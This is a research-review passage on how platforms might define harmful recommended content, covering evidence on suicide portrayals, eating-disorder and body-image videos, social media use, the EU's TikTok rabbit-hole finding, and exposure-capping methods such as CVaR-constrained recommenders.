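It is unclear whether such a rule would save lives. Many countries have guidelines for journalists reporting on suicide, such as leaving out the method and including sources of help. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, pooled 15 studies from 11 countries and found that the share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third after the guidelines came out. Only three of the studies counted suicides, too few to show whether the number fell.

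### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

Fiction is harder to judge, as the best-known case shows. On 31 March 2017 Netflix released "13 Reasons Why", a series about a teenage girl's suicide that showed the death in graphic detail. Two teams then examined monthly US death records.

*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) compared suicides after the show's release with the number expected from the existing trend and seasonal pattern. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than expected (95% interval 9% to 53%), and the team estimated 195 additional suicides between April and December. Rates in older age groups didn't change significantly, nor did homicides, which the team used as a check for wider social causes. A 2019 analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues found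 that from April to June, among people aged 10 to 19, suicides were 12.4% higher than expected for males and 21.7% higher for females. It found no excess in other age groups.

The teams disagree about how the effect differed by sex. Bridge and colleagues had expected a larger effect on girls, who share the main character's sex, but found a significant rise only among boys. Their rate ratio was 1.35 for boys (1.12 to 1.64) and 1.15 for girls (0.89 to 1.50). The two intervals overlap widely, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. With only about 36 suicides a month among girls before the release, the team could easily have missed a real increase.

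Timing is a more serious problem. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend from the same data and found that the April rise among boys was no larger than the one in March, before anyone could watch the series. Youth suicide was also rising quickly for other reasons, and the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017.

In *Formal Comment*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied that their models did allow for trends and that Romer had ignored the seasonal pattern. They added that his analysis had reproduced the April increase. They attributed the March rise to Netflix's trailers, which had targeted young people throughout the month. In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer (2020) thought it implausible that advertising a series could do as much harm as the series itself.

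Romer is more convincing about the later months. Of the 195 additional deaths in the original estimate, 137 came after April, and the rate was above the forecast again in December. But Niederkrotenthaler and Stack's team found from Twitter and Instagram posts that public interest in the series was negligible after June. A forecast that was too low would explain December better than the series would. The homicide check can't rule out a low forecast, because a cause specific to youth suicide wouldn't affect homicides. The case for some effect in the spring is stronger, since the rise affected only the series' young audience and coincided with its promotion and release.

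Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues searched for evidence on fiction in general for *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021). They judged only two studies of suicide deaths good enough for their main analysis. Both were about this series, one in the United States and one in Canada, and together they gave a rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27). The team had the data from both studies and modelled the promotional month separately, which addresses part of Romer's criticism. But results for one series in two countries can't show how fiction usually affects suicide, and the team also found likely publication bias.

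The series may have helped some viewers. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about it, lists benefits including less stigma and more willingness to discuss mental health, but it also lists more severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm in vulnerable viewers. A single number for the whole population would combine these benefits and harms. The evidence justifies keeping graphic portrayals of suicide out of children's recommendations as a precaution, but it doesn't support a rule against fiction that deals with the subject.

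### Ideal bodies and eating disorder content

Many experiments have studied content like the weight-loss clip, but few have measured serious outcomes. *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts* cites a 2008 meta-analysis of 77 experimental and correlational studies, which linked media images of thin women to greater body dissatisfaction among women (0.28 SD) and to eating-related attitudes and behaviour (0.30 SD). These effects are much larger than those for social media use as a whole, but they are mostly based on how people feel or answer a questionnaire shortly after looking at pictures.

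Newer experiments use social media posts. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image research* reviewed 38 of these experiments, which had samples of 47 to 501 people, most of them women. An experiment that divides 47 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. With 501 people, the threshold is about 0.25. Small studies that find an effect will therefore tend to overestimate its size.

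Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, tested content that nearly every definition would cover. They showed 273 women aged 18 to 28 either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos and measured body image before and after. Body satisfaction fell most in the pro-anorexia group, which also came to accept society's beauty standards more strongly. Satisfaction fell in the neutral group too, so the difference between the two declines is a better estimate of the content's effect than the pro-anorexia group's full decline, which is too large. The experiment can't show whether anyone developed an eating disorder. In earlier research that Blackburn and Hogg cite, people already diagnosed with one reported worse symptoms after viewing such content on Tumblr for ten minutes.

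The evidence on ordinary fitness content is less consistent. In an experiment by Pryde and Prichard, young Australian women who watched fitness videos on TikTok compared their appearance with others' more and felt worse, but their body dissatisfaction didn't change. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that those videos emphasised what bodies can do and lacked the harmful themes common in other fitness content. If they are right, "fitness content" is too broad a category, and the research might support a narrower one based on those harmful themes.

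Researchers have paid little attention to before-and-after clips. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, point out that such images also suggest that anyone can attain the ideal. This could make the comparison more painful, or it could encourage someone whose doctor has advised them to lose weight. A platform that treats before-and-after clips like pictures of thin models is assuming, with little evidence, that both affect viewers in the same way.

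It would also restrict a great deal of content. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino et al., 2026) describes a count of 1,000 TikTok videos posted under hashtags such as #weightloss and #nutrition, in which a fifth showed somebody's weight transformation. The review covers 58 articles on TikTok, body image and eating disorders, including 22 experimental studies, and most participants were young women from unrepresentative samples. It found signs that videos encouraging people to accept their bodies, or to think about them less, can help. But a creator's good intentions are an unreliable basis for a category of safe content. The review also mentions a girl whose feed filled with videos meant to *combat* anorexia, which she said inspired her to restrict her food.

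*TikTok and Eating Disorders*, another 2026 review, found mostly cross-sectional studies and little research that follows people over time or recruits patients. In a cross-sectional study, the illness may have come before the diet videos, because someone with an eating disorder will search for them and a recommender system will supply more. The evidence still seems sufficient to justify demoting explicitly pro-eating-disorder content, because demoting a harmless post by mistake loses little of value, while missing a harmful one could hurt someone who is already ill. The same reasoning doesn't justify demoting flattering photographs in general.

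### Emotional posts on Facebook

A platform could instead use a much simpler category, negative content. Facebook tested something close to this in January 2012. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week, Facebook left some positive posts out of some users' News Feeds and some negative posts out of others', and the researchers counted emotional words in what those users then wrote.

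People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly one word in a thousand. With a sample this large, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the words people post are a poor measure of their health, because users may have adjusted their tone to match their friends' without feeling any different.

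The study is better known for the controversy over its ethics. Facebook hadn't asked the users for specific consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern. For defining harm, the experiment gives no reason to demote negative posts in general, a category that would also include pleas for help.

### Surveys of social media use

Most of the public argument is about time spent on social media, not about recommended content. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed three large surveys from the United States and Britain, with 355,358 respondents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so the paper compared results across the range of alternatives. Technology use was negatively associated with wellbeing but explained at most 0.4% of the variation. *Underestimating Digital Media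 Harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020) objected that this approach combined social media with television and girls with boys, and argued that heavy social media use among girls had a stronger negative association with wellbeing.

Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of Algorithmic Recommendations Are ‘Bad’*, put the typical correlation between digital technology or social media and wellbeing at about −0.12, based on earlier reviews. They compare it with the correlation of −0.11 between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ, which has supported decades of regulation. The comparison shows that small correlations can matter. But regulators also have strong evidence that lead causes the damage, whereas the correlation with social media may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

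Even if screen time were proven to affect wellbeing, we would learn little about the effects of particular content. Two girls may each spend two hours a day in the same app, one watching cooking lessons and the other pro-anorexia videos, and a survey of hours would give them the same score. Measuring total hours also heavily dilutes any effect of the pro-anorexia videos. Suppose each daily hour of such content lowered wellbeing by 0.2 SD, and it filled 5% of the average feed. An extra daily hour in the app would then include an average of three minutes of it and lower wellbeing by 0.01 SD. A researcher could easily miss such a small effect in a survey and conclude that the app was safe, even though the content was dangerous to the people who saw the most of it.

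### Facebook's arrival and people who quit

Stronger evidence about cause comes from events that changed who had access. Facebook opened to US colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, mainly through symptoms of depression. Students whose characteristics made them most susceptible to mental illness also began to use more mental health care. The evidence suggests that mental health worsened because students compared themselves unfavourably with other students.

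This design assumes that, after allowing for earlier differences, the colleges differed only in timing, and the paper's checks support that assumption. The study has limited relevance to recommender systems because most of the expansion took place before Facebook introduced News Feed in September 2006. Students at that stage were mainly looking up one another's profiles. The result shows that a social network can harm mental health without a ranked feed of videos, but not how much a modern feed adds to that harm.

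Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their social media accounts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news and reported wellbeing about 0.09 SD higher than the control group. A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025), covered the six weeks before the 2020 election, with control groups that deactivated for only the first week.

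| Study | Platform | Participants | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 election | Facebook | About 2,700 recruited | 0.09 SD, subjective wellbeing |
| 2020 election | Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 SD, emotional state |
| 2020 election | Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 SD, emotional state |

The average effects are small but consistent. In the 2020 study, exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram result is consistent with the worry about body image but doesn't test it. Participants knew whether they had quit, and some may have expected to feel better. An election season may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media.

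Deactivating an account removes everything at once, including diet videos, messages from friends and political arguments, so deactivation experiments can't show which of these a platform should demote. Experiments that change only a feed's ranking are more informative about that.

### Small averages and large individual effects

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and their colleagues at the University of Amsterdam argue that researchers should estimate effects separately for each person. In *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent* (2020), they questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week and compared how each one felt after heavier and lighter social media use. After passive use (looking at posts without interacting), 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

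The average effect across such a group can be close to zero. Suppose the 46% gained 0.1 SD each and the 10% lost 0.4 SD each. The mean change would be 0.46 × 0.1 − 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.006 SD. Nearly any study would report this as no effect, even though one teenager in ten had a substantial loss.

The percentages are uncertain. Each teenager gave about 34 answers on average, and a correlation calculated from 34 answers has a standard error of about 0.17, so chance alone would make some people look helped and others harmed. A larger study by the same group, *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* (2021), questioned several hundred teenagers over three weeks. It found little or no effect on self-esteem for 88% of them, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%. Both studies are also observational, so the correlations may arise because low mood leads people to open the app.

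Meta's own research also suggests that effects vary from person to person. According to Hilbert and colleagues, the headline on an internal study was that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, but the same chart showed that 37% said it made them feel better. Those answers measure what teenagers believe about the app's effect, which they may misjudge.

Anyone writing a definition should look for susceptible groups before dismissing a category of content because of its average effect. They should choose those groups in advance and for a reason, such as a history of eating disorders, because a researcher who searches through enough subgroups afterwards will find one that appears to be harmed.

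### Effects on whole groups

Researchers who experiment on individuals assume that treating one person doesn't affect the others, which is often untrue of social media. A student who quits Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and feel excluded. If the whole class quit, the invitations would move elsewhere, and the appearance standards the class had absorbed from the app might change too. Researchers can't detect this shared effect by removing one student, and her exclusion may hide some of the benefit of quitting. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), uses this argument to explain why experiments find effects much smaller than the decline in teenage mental health.

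The college study helps test for group effects because whole campuses gained access together. Its effect of 0.085 SD is close to the 0.09 SD found when individuals left Facebook in 2018. The measures and periods differ too much for a firm comparison, but the similar results don't suggest a very large group effect. Such an effect remains possible, since neither study covers children who grew up with smartphones.

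Content rules also have a group effect, because creators respond to them. If a platform demotes before-and-after clips for 1% of viewers, creators will hardly notice and will keep making them. If it demotes the clips for everyone, creators will make something else, perhaps cooking lessons or a subtler version of the same clip. A test on a small share of viewers can't show what creators would make instead.

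### The science behind the 2026 verdicts

In March 2026, verdicts against Meta and YouTube in US lawsuits over harm to young users made this research a subject of public dispute. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that the products were defectively designed, according to Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Masnick contends that the science doesn't show social media to be inherently harmful to children, and he also opposes the verdicts on legal grounds.

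Masnick relies largely on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi thinks that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but the wrong one for the vast majority. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, criticizes Haidt more broadly. Zuckerman quotes her in *The social network in the dock* as saying that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations".

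Haidt's side links smartphones and social media to anxiety, depression, disordered eating and suicidality in young people. The evidence above gives this position some support. Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened mental health, people who left Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better on average, and a small average effect may include severe harm to a few people. The argument has persuaded governments to act, including Australia's, which banned social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025.

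Courts and researchers are partly answering different questions. A court hearing one young person's claim has to decide whether a product contributed to that person's injuries, while the research mostly estimates an average effect over a population. A small average effect is compatible with serious injury to one user, so it can neither refute nor establish such a claim. To find that the product contributed, jurors need evidence about the individual, such as her medical history, what the app showed her and when her symptoms began.

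Nesi's position has a practical advantage, which Masnick also stresses, in that a claim about a few users with compulsive, damaging habits is easier to defend and gives a platform something specific to fix. Calling every heavy user an addict weakens the case against the company. The science supports the idea that a verdict for a particular plaintiff could be correct, but not that the verdicts prove social media harms most children. Because the lawsuits concerned design, the verdicts are also of little help in deciding which videos belong in a definition of harmful content.

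### Strength of the evidence by category

The ratings below are judgements about how well the research supports a claim of harm (or, for stories of coping, of benefit).

| Category | Best evidence | Strength | Use in a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of celebrity suicides | 14 before-and-after studies, 13% more suicides | Fairly strong | Include, with care for responsible reporting |
| Reports that describe a suicide method | 11 before-and-after studies, 30% more suicides by that method | Fairly strong | Include |
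| Any mention of suicide | Five studies, no clear change per article | Inconclusive | Too broad |
| Stories of coping with a suicidal crisis | Six trials, suicidal thoughts 0.22 SD lower in vulnerable people | Moderate, for a short-term benefit | Exempt |
| Graphic fictional suicide | Two main studies of one series, 18% more suicides among the young | Weak to moderate, disputed | Restrict for children as a precaution |
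| Pro-eating-disorder content | Small experiments, worse body image straight afterwards | Moderate for body image, weak for illness | Include, because a miss is costly |
| Idealised bodies | 77 studies, body dissatisfaction 0.28 SD higher | Moderate for short-term feelings | Look for a narrower category |
| Before-and-after weight-loss clips | Very few direct tests | Weak | Test before including |
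| Violent games | Longitudinal correlations of 0.06 to 0.08 with aggression | Weak, disputed | Needs separate evidence of harm to viewers |
| Negative posts in general | One experiment on 689,003 users, about 0.02 SD on word choice | Strong for a tiny effect on wording, none for health | Leave out |
| Social media use as a whole | Deactivation trials, 0.04 to 0.09 SD | Fairly strong for a small average effect | Not a content category |

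## Deciding whether harm lies in single items or in repeated exposure

One flattering "after" photograph probably does most viewers little harm, but forty of them in an evening might do more. Before it labels anything, a platform therefore has to decide whether to look for harm in certain items, in the amount a person sees, in the order of the items, or in the match between an item and a viewer.

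| Unit | Harm arises when | Example | What the platform must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Someone sees the video even once | Instructions for extreme dieting | A label for each video |
| Amount | A person sees too much of one kind | A fifth of a month's feed is about weight loss | Labels and each user's views |
| Sequence | The videos come in a run, or grow more extreme | Twenty weight-loss clips in a row | Labels, views and their order |
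| Match | A particular person sees it | A calorie count shown to someone recovering from an eating disorder | Something about the person |

Rules that judge each item separately are the simplest, and they suit content that can do harm in one viewing, such as a description of a suicide method. They work badly for content that is harmful only after repeated viewing, because any rule strict enough to block the fortieth similar clip would also block the first.

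Amount and sequence are easy to confuse. Two people may each see 20 weight-loss clips among 100 videos, but one sees them scattered through the day and the other sees them in an unbroken run. Counting the clips does not distinguish these two people. A rule against runs, in turn, may barely change the amount, because weight-loss clips can fill half the feed without two ever appearing in a row.

Ofcom added two kinds of content to the UK's categories, body stigma and depression content. It reasoned that the risk of significant harm comes mainly from seeing such content in high volume, which recommender systems can supply. A platform that accepts this reasoning still has to choose a number for "high volume", and a reviewer looking at one post can't tell whether its next viewer has already reached that number.

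### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The most important test of this idea so far began on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated content is about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the Commission gave weight-loss videos as an example. Someone who keeps watching or liking them gets more, and the possible results include anxiety, body dissatisfaction and a worsened eating disorder.

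*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could look harmless alone but become damaging through repetition. The case therefore depends on how many such videos a user sees and in what order, and TikTok couldn't answer it by removing more videos.

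The Commission found that TikTok did not adequately assess, as Article 34 requires, how its recommender system may lead people into repeated exposure. It also found that TikTok's measures to reduce the risk don't work well enough. TikTok mixes other subjects into the feed, a technique called dispersion, but the Commission thinks this leaves too much repetition. Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, to stop using viewing time as a signal, to make its controls easier to use and to test the algorithm regularly.

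TikTok rejected the findings. The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes the company as calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distort its platform's architecture. TikTok also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of global annual turnover.

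Outsiders can't yet judge the finding about TikTok's measures. Officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. One official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos, which is too vague for an engineer to use as a threshold.

The finding about risk assessment is easier to check because TikTok has published its 2025 assessment. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even when every video follows the rules, as Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* But TikTok rated this risk as part of a broad group that also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated the group medium-high before its safeguards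 and medium after them. The evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola argues, removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The assessment also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. A useful assessment would report for how many users one theme made up more than a given share of the videos they saw, with and without dispersion.

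### What item rules would have left in one feed

*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document from 2023. The document shows that the company withheld a safeguard against clusters of harmful content from 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, so that they could serve as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of entering the experiment.

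A letter to TikTok from two senators, published by the US Senate (2026), cites the company's review of the 7,563 videos one user saw in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. If moderators had removed every rule-breaking video, and all of those had been on these themes, the themes would still have made up about 70% of his feed (63 of the remaining 90 percentage points), so perfect enforcement of the rules on individual videos would have barely changed the concentration.

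One case can't show that the feed caused his death, or how often dispersion prevents such a feed. Comparing the two groups could show how well dispersion works, and the senators have asked TikTok for the results. Withholding a safeguard at random is a sound way to measure its effect, but TikTok included minors, and its document describes balancing safety against the ability to measure the effect on daily users. A more careful design would have excluded minors and restored the safeguard for any account whose exposure exceeded a fixed limit.

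### Averages and the most exposed users

A platform that measures harm by the amount of exposure also has to choose a statistic, and average exposure can mislead. Suppose weight-loss content makes up 1% of the feed for 950 of 1,000 users and 21% for the other 50. The mean is (950 × 1% + 50 × 21%) / 1,000 = 2%, which seems harmless. The table compares three ways to reduce this mean.

| Policy | The 950 | The 50 | Mean of all 1,000 |
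|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Cut everyone's exposure by a quarter | 0.75% | about 16% | 1.5% |
| Cap each person at 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Remove it for the 950 only | 0% | 21% | 1.05% |

The quarter cut reduces the mean but leaves the 50 people heavily exposed. The cap lowers their exposure to 5% and doesn't affect anyone else. The last policy is absurd because it helps only the people who had almost no exposure, yet it produces the lowest mean. A team with a target for average exposure would have a reason to prefer it.

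Which policy prevents the most harm depends on how harm rises with exposure. If each extra video did the same damage to anyone who watched it, the mean would be the right statistic and the absurd policy would prevent the most harm. If harm rose with the square of exposure, the cap would remove about 90% of it and the absurd policy about 4%. Most experiments on body image compare some exposure with none, so they show little about the shape of this curve. People who worry about rabbit holes assume that the curve steepens. This assumption seems a reasonable precaution, particularly if heavy exposure is also more common among vulnerable people.

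A cap also needs a unit, such as a share of the videos watched or a daily count. A 5% limit allows 2 weight-loss videos a day to someone who watches 40 videos and 25 to someone who watches 500. If the concern is how often viewers compare their bodies with other people's, the platform should limit the count as well as the share.

### Training a system to protect the most exposed

Singh and colleagues (2020) trained a recommender system to account for repeated exposure. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the most reward over time. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that their system seeks positive feedback from users while limiting users' cumulative exposure to health risk. The limit uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes.

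For exposure, CVaR at the 95% level is the mean among the most exposed 5% of users. In the example these are the 50 people, so CVaR is 21% at the start, about 16% after the quarter cut and 5% under the cap. The absurd policy leaves it at 21%. If *X* is a user's exposure and *α* is the level, the usual formula is:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\nu} \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - \nu,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

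Here *ν* is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which users exceed it, counting users below it as zero. If *ν* is 1%, only the 50 users exceed it, each by 20 points, so the average excess is 1 point. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 20 points, and adding the threshold gives 21%. The formula suits machine learning because an algorithm can adjust *ν* and the recommendations together.

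A system of this kind typically learns as follows:

1. Give each item a health-risk score, and add up the scores of everything a user sees over a period.
2. Estimate CVaR from many users' totals.
3. Adjust the recommendations to gain more positive feedback, with a penalty on the series of recommendations that produced totals above the threshold.
4. Raise the penalty while CVaR is over the limit, and relax it when CVaR is under.

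The penalty depends on the most exposed users' feeds, so removing an occasional weight-loss video from everyone else's would do little to reduce it. But CVaR is an average, so a limit of 5% would allow 45 of the 50 to see 1% and the other five to see 41%. A platform can guard against this by applying CVaR to a smaller group, such as the top 0.5%, or by adding a cap for each person.

Protecting the worst-off usually makes the average outcome worse. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested a limit on tail risk in a system that recommended adverts over 15 steps. The limit lowered the average number of clicks but raised the number in the worst cases. Because the outcomes were clicks, the test shows the trade-off but not whether such a limit would benefit health.

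The penalty also has to last. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a failure called replay, in which a system suppresses harmful content after a warning but repeats the same series of recommendations once the penalty has faded. This could explain why "not interested" stops working, although the Commission hasn't identified the cause. The paper's diagnostic would suit an audit of any feed. The auditor exposes the system to a harmful pattern, waits for the penalty to fade, then presents the same situation again to see whether the pattern returns.

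### When recommendations change what people want

A cap doesn't account for the possibility that recommendations change a user's taste. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) asks how to tell whether a food recommender is fostering unhealthy eating or merely reflecting what its users already liked. Examining recommendations one at a time can't answer this, because taste changes over many of them.

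Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, modelled such a change. Their recommender never shows harmful items, which exist only outside the platform. A user either clicks something recommended or looks elsewhere, and may then choose something harmful. The platform wants many clicks and little harm, so it maximises:

$$p_{click} - \lambda \, p_{harm}, \qquad p_{harm} = (1 - p_{click}) \, \frac{s_H}{s_{all}}$$

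The weight *λ* sets how heavily the formula penalizes harm. The fraction is the share of all items' total appeal to this user that comes from harmful items. If tastes never change, the fraction is fixed, and the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. Chee and colleagues proved that the best policy is then to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, however large *λ* is.

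The result is different once each choice shifts the user's taste. In the model, the new taste mixes the person's original taste *u*<sub>0</sub>, the item just chosen *v<sub>t</sub>* and the current taste *u<sub>t</sub>*:

$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_0 + \alpha v_t + (1 - \alpha - \beta) u_t$$

On a scale from 0 (ordinary cooking) to 1 (extreme dieting), a hypothetical viewer's original and current tastes are both 0.2. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.15, a permitted diet video at 0.6 moves her taste to 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.40. A second one moves it to 0.47, and if she kept watching them it would settle at about 0.51. With cooking videos at 0.1, it would settle at about 0.12. The platform has shown her nothing extreme in either case, but after the diet videos she is more likely to choose extreme material when she finds it elsewhere.

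To reduce harm, the recommender has to account for how its recommendations will change the user's taste. One shortcut is to choose the best recommendations for the user's current taste, work out what taste they will produce, and repeat. Chee and colleagues proved that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because every round ignores *λ* for the reason above. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the taste the user eventually settles on, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

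They tested it on film ratings, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. Compared with a policy that assumed fixed tastes, the method lowered the probability of a harmful choice from 7.1% to 5.5% for action films and raised the click probability from 78% to 81%. It did better on both measures in all five genres. The films and ratings were real, but the users' reactions came from the model, so the test can't show that people's tastes change this way. A violent film is also a poor stand-in for pro-anorexia material.

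Unlike a cap, the model accounts for what users do after they leave the app, but it doesn't treat repetition as harmful in itself. The model also requires a platform to steer people's tastes on purpose, which some researchers regard as a form of manipulation. Ordinary ranking may change tastes too, without anyone choosing the direction. Still, a company that plans such changes should tell users about them and let them object.

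### Finding vulnerable users without diagnosing them

Because effects differ from person to person, the most precise unit is the match between content and viewer, but it is also the most intrusive. A platform could train a model to predict who has an eating disorder, but the model would make many mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have one, and the model detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 people correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false. The correct flags would also create a privacy risk, because the company would hold a list of people with a serious illness, some of whom haven't told anyone. EU data protection law restricts the use of health data, and a predicted diagnosis would probably count as health data.

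A better approach is to act on the feed. The platform already records that weight-loss videos made up 21% of what an account was shown last week, and it can reduce that share without deciding why the person watched them. The same rule would apply to a dietitian, a bodybuilder and a teenager who is ill. It would protect the teenager without labelling her, though it would inconvenience the dietitian somewhat.

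Exposure limits don't protect people who can be harmed by a little content. Three calorie counts a week may be too many for someone recovering from an eating disorder, and no sensible cap would be low enough to block them. User controls suit these people better. They can choose a setting such as "show me less about weight and dieting" without explaining why, and the platform should keep it on until they change it. The platform shouldn't treat the setting as evidence of illness, use it for advertising or share it. Platforms can also protect users based on age without requiring a diagnosis, though many children give a false age.

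Few people change their settings, and those in the early stages of an illness may not want to. A platform therefore needs a default limit for everyone as well as stricter limits that people can choose. It can set the default without identifying anyone, by working out what share of the feed it could remove with almost no user missing it.

### People who look for the content on purpose

Some of the 50 heavily exposed users may be looking for support. The 5% cap removes about three-quarters of the weight-related posts they see. If the label covers everything about eating disorders, the cap also removes recovery diaries and advice from people who have been ill. Evidence that stories of coping can reduce suicidal thoughts suggests that hiding such posts could also cause harm.

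A narrower label protects recovery posts best, because a cap on diet promotion needn't count them. Where reviewers can't reliably separate the two, the platform can apply the cap only to posts it recommends unasked, leaving searches and followed accounts alone. This respects users' deliberate choices better than relying on viewing time does. But it doesn't help newcomers who haven't yet found anyone to follow, so the platform could fill some of the space left by the cap with recovery accounts that clinicians and former patients have reviewed.

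Choosing content deliberately doesn't prove that it benefits the viewer. Someone with anorexia may search for material that makes her worse and follow the people who post it. The Commission's preference for explicit signals over viewing time would not help her, because she would explicitly ask for more. Instructions for extreme dieting therefore need a rule that applies to each item, however the viewer finds it. An adult who asks for more ordinary weight-loss videos should probably get them, with an easy way to change her mind later.

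## Rating and labelling content

Someone must decide which videos count as weight-loss videos before a platform can cap them, penalise them in its value function or prevent long runs of them. Rating boards for films, television and games have labelled content for decades, so their methods are the obvious place to start. The main limitation of these methods is scale, because a board may examine hundreds of titles a year, while a large video app receives millions of uploads a day.

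### How rating boards decide

In the United States, parents working for the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the film studios' trade body, rate films. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) bar raters from having other ties to the entertainment industry and require ordinary raters to have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join. Raters watch the whole film, submit preliminary ballots, discuss it and agree on a rating from G (all ages) to NC-17 (nobody aged 17 or under). According to NBC DFW, at least five raters must see each film, and a simple majority decides the rating.

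Some of the criteria are almost mechanical. One harsh sexual swear word, used as an expletive, puts a film in PG-13, which warns parents of children under 13. A second puts it in R, which requires under-17s to bring an adult. The raters can override this rule by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept a PG-13 rating given the context.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) uses trained staff, rather than a panel of parents, to assign ratings, and it revises its guidelines after consulting the public. It spoke to 12,000 people for the 2024 edition, according to its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. American television networks rate their own programmes.

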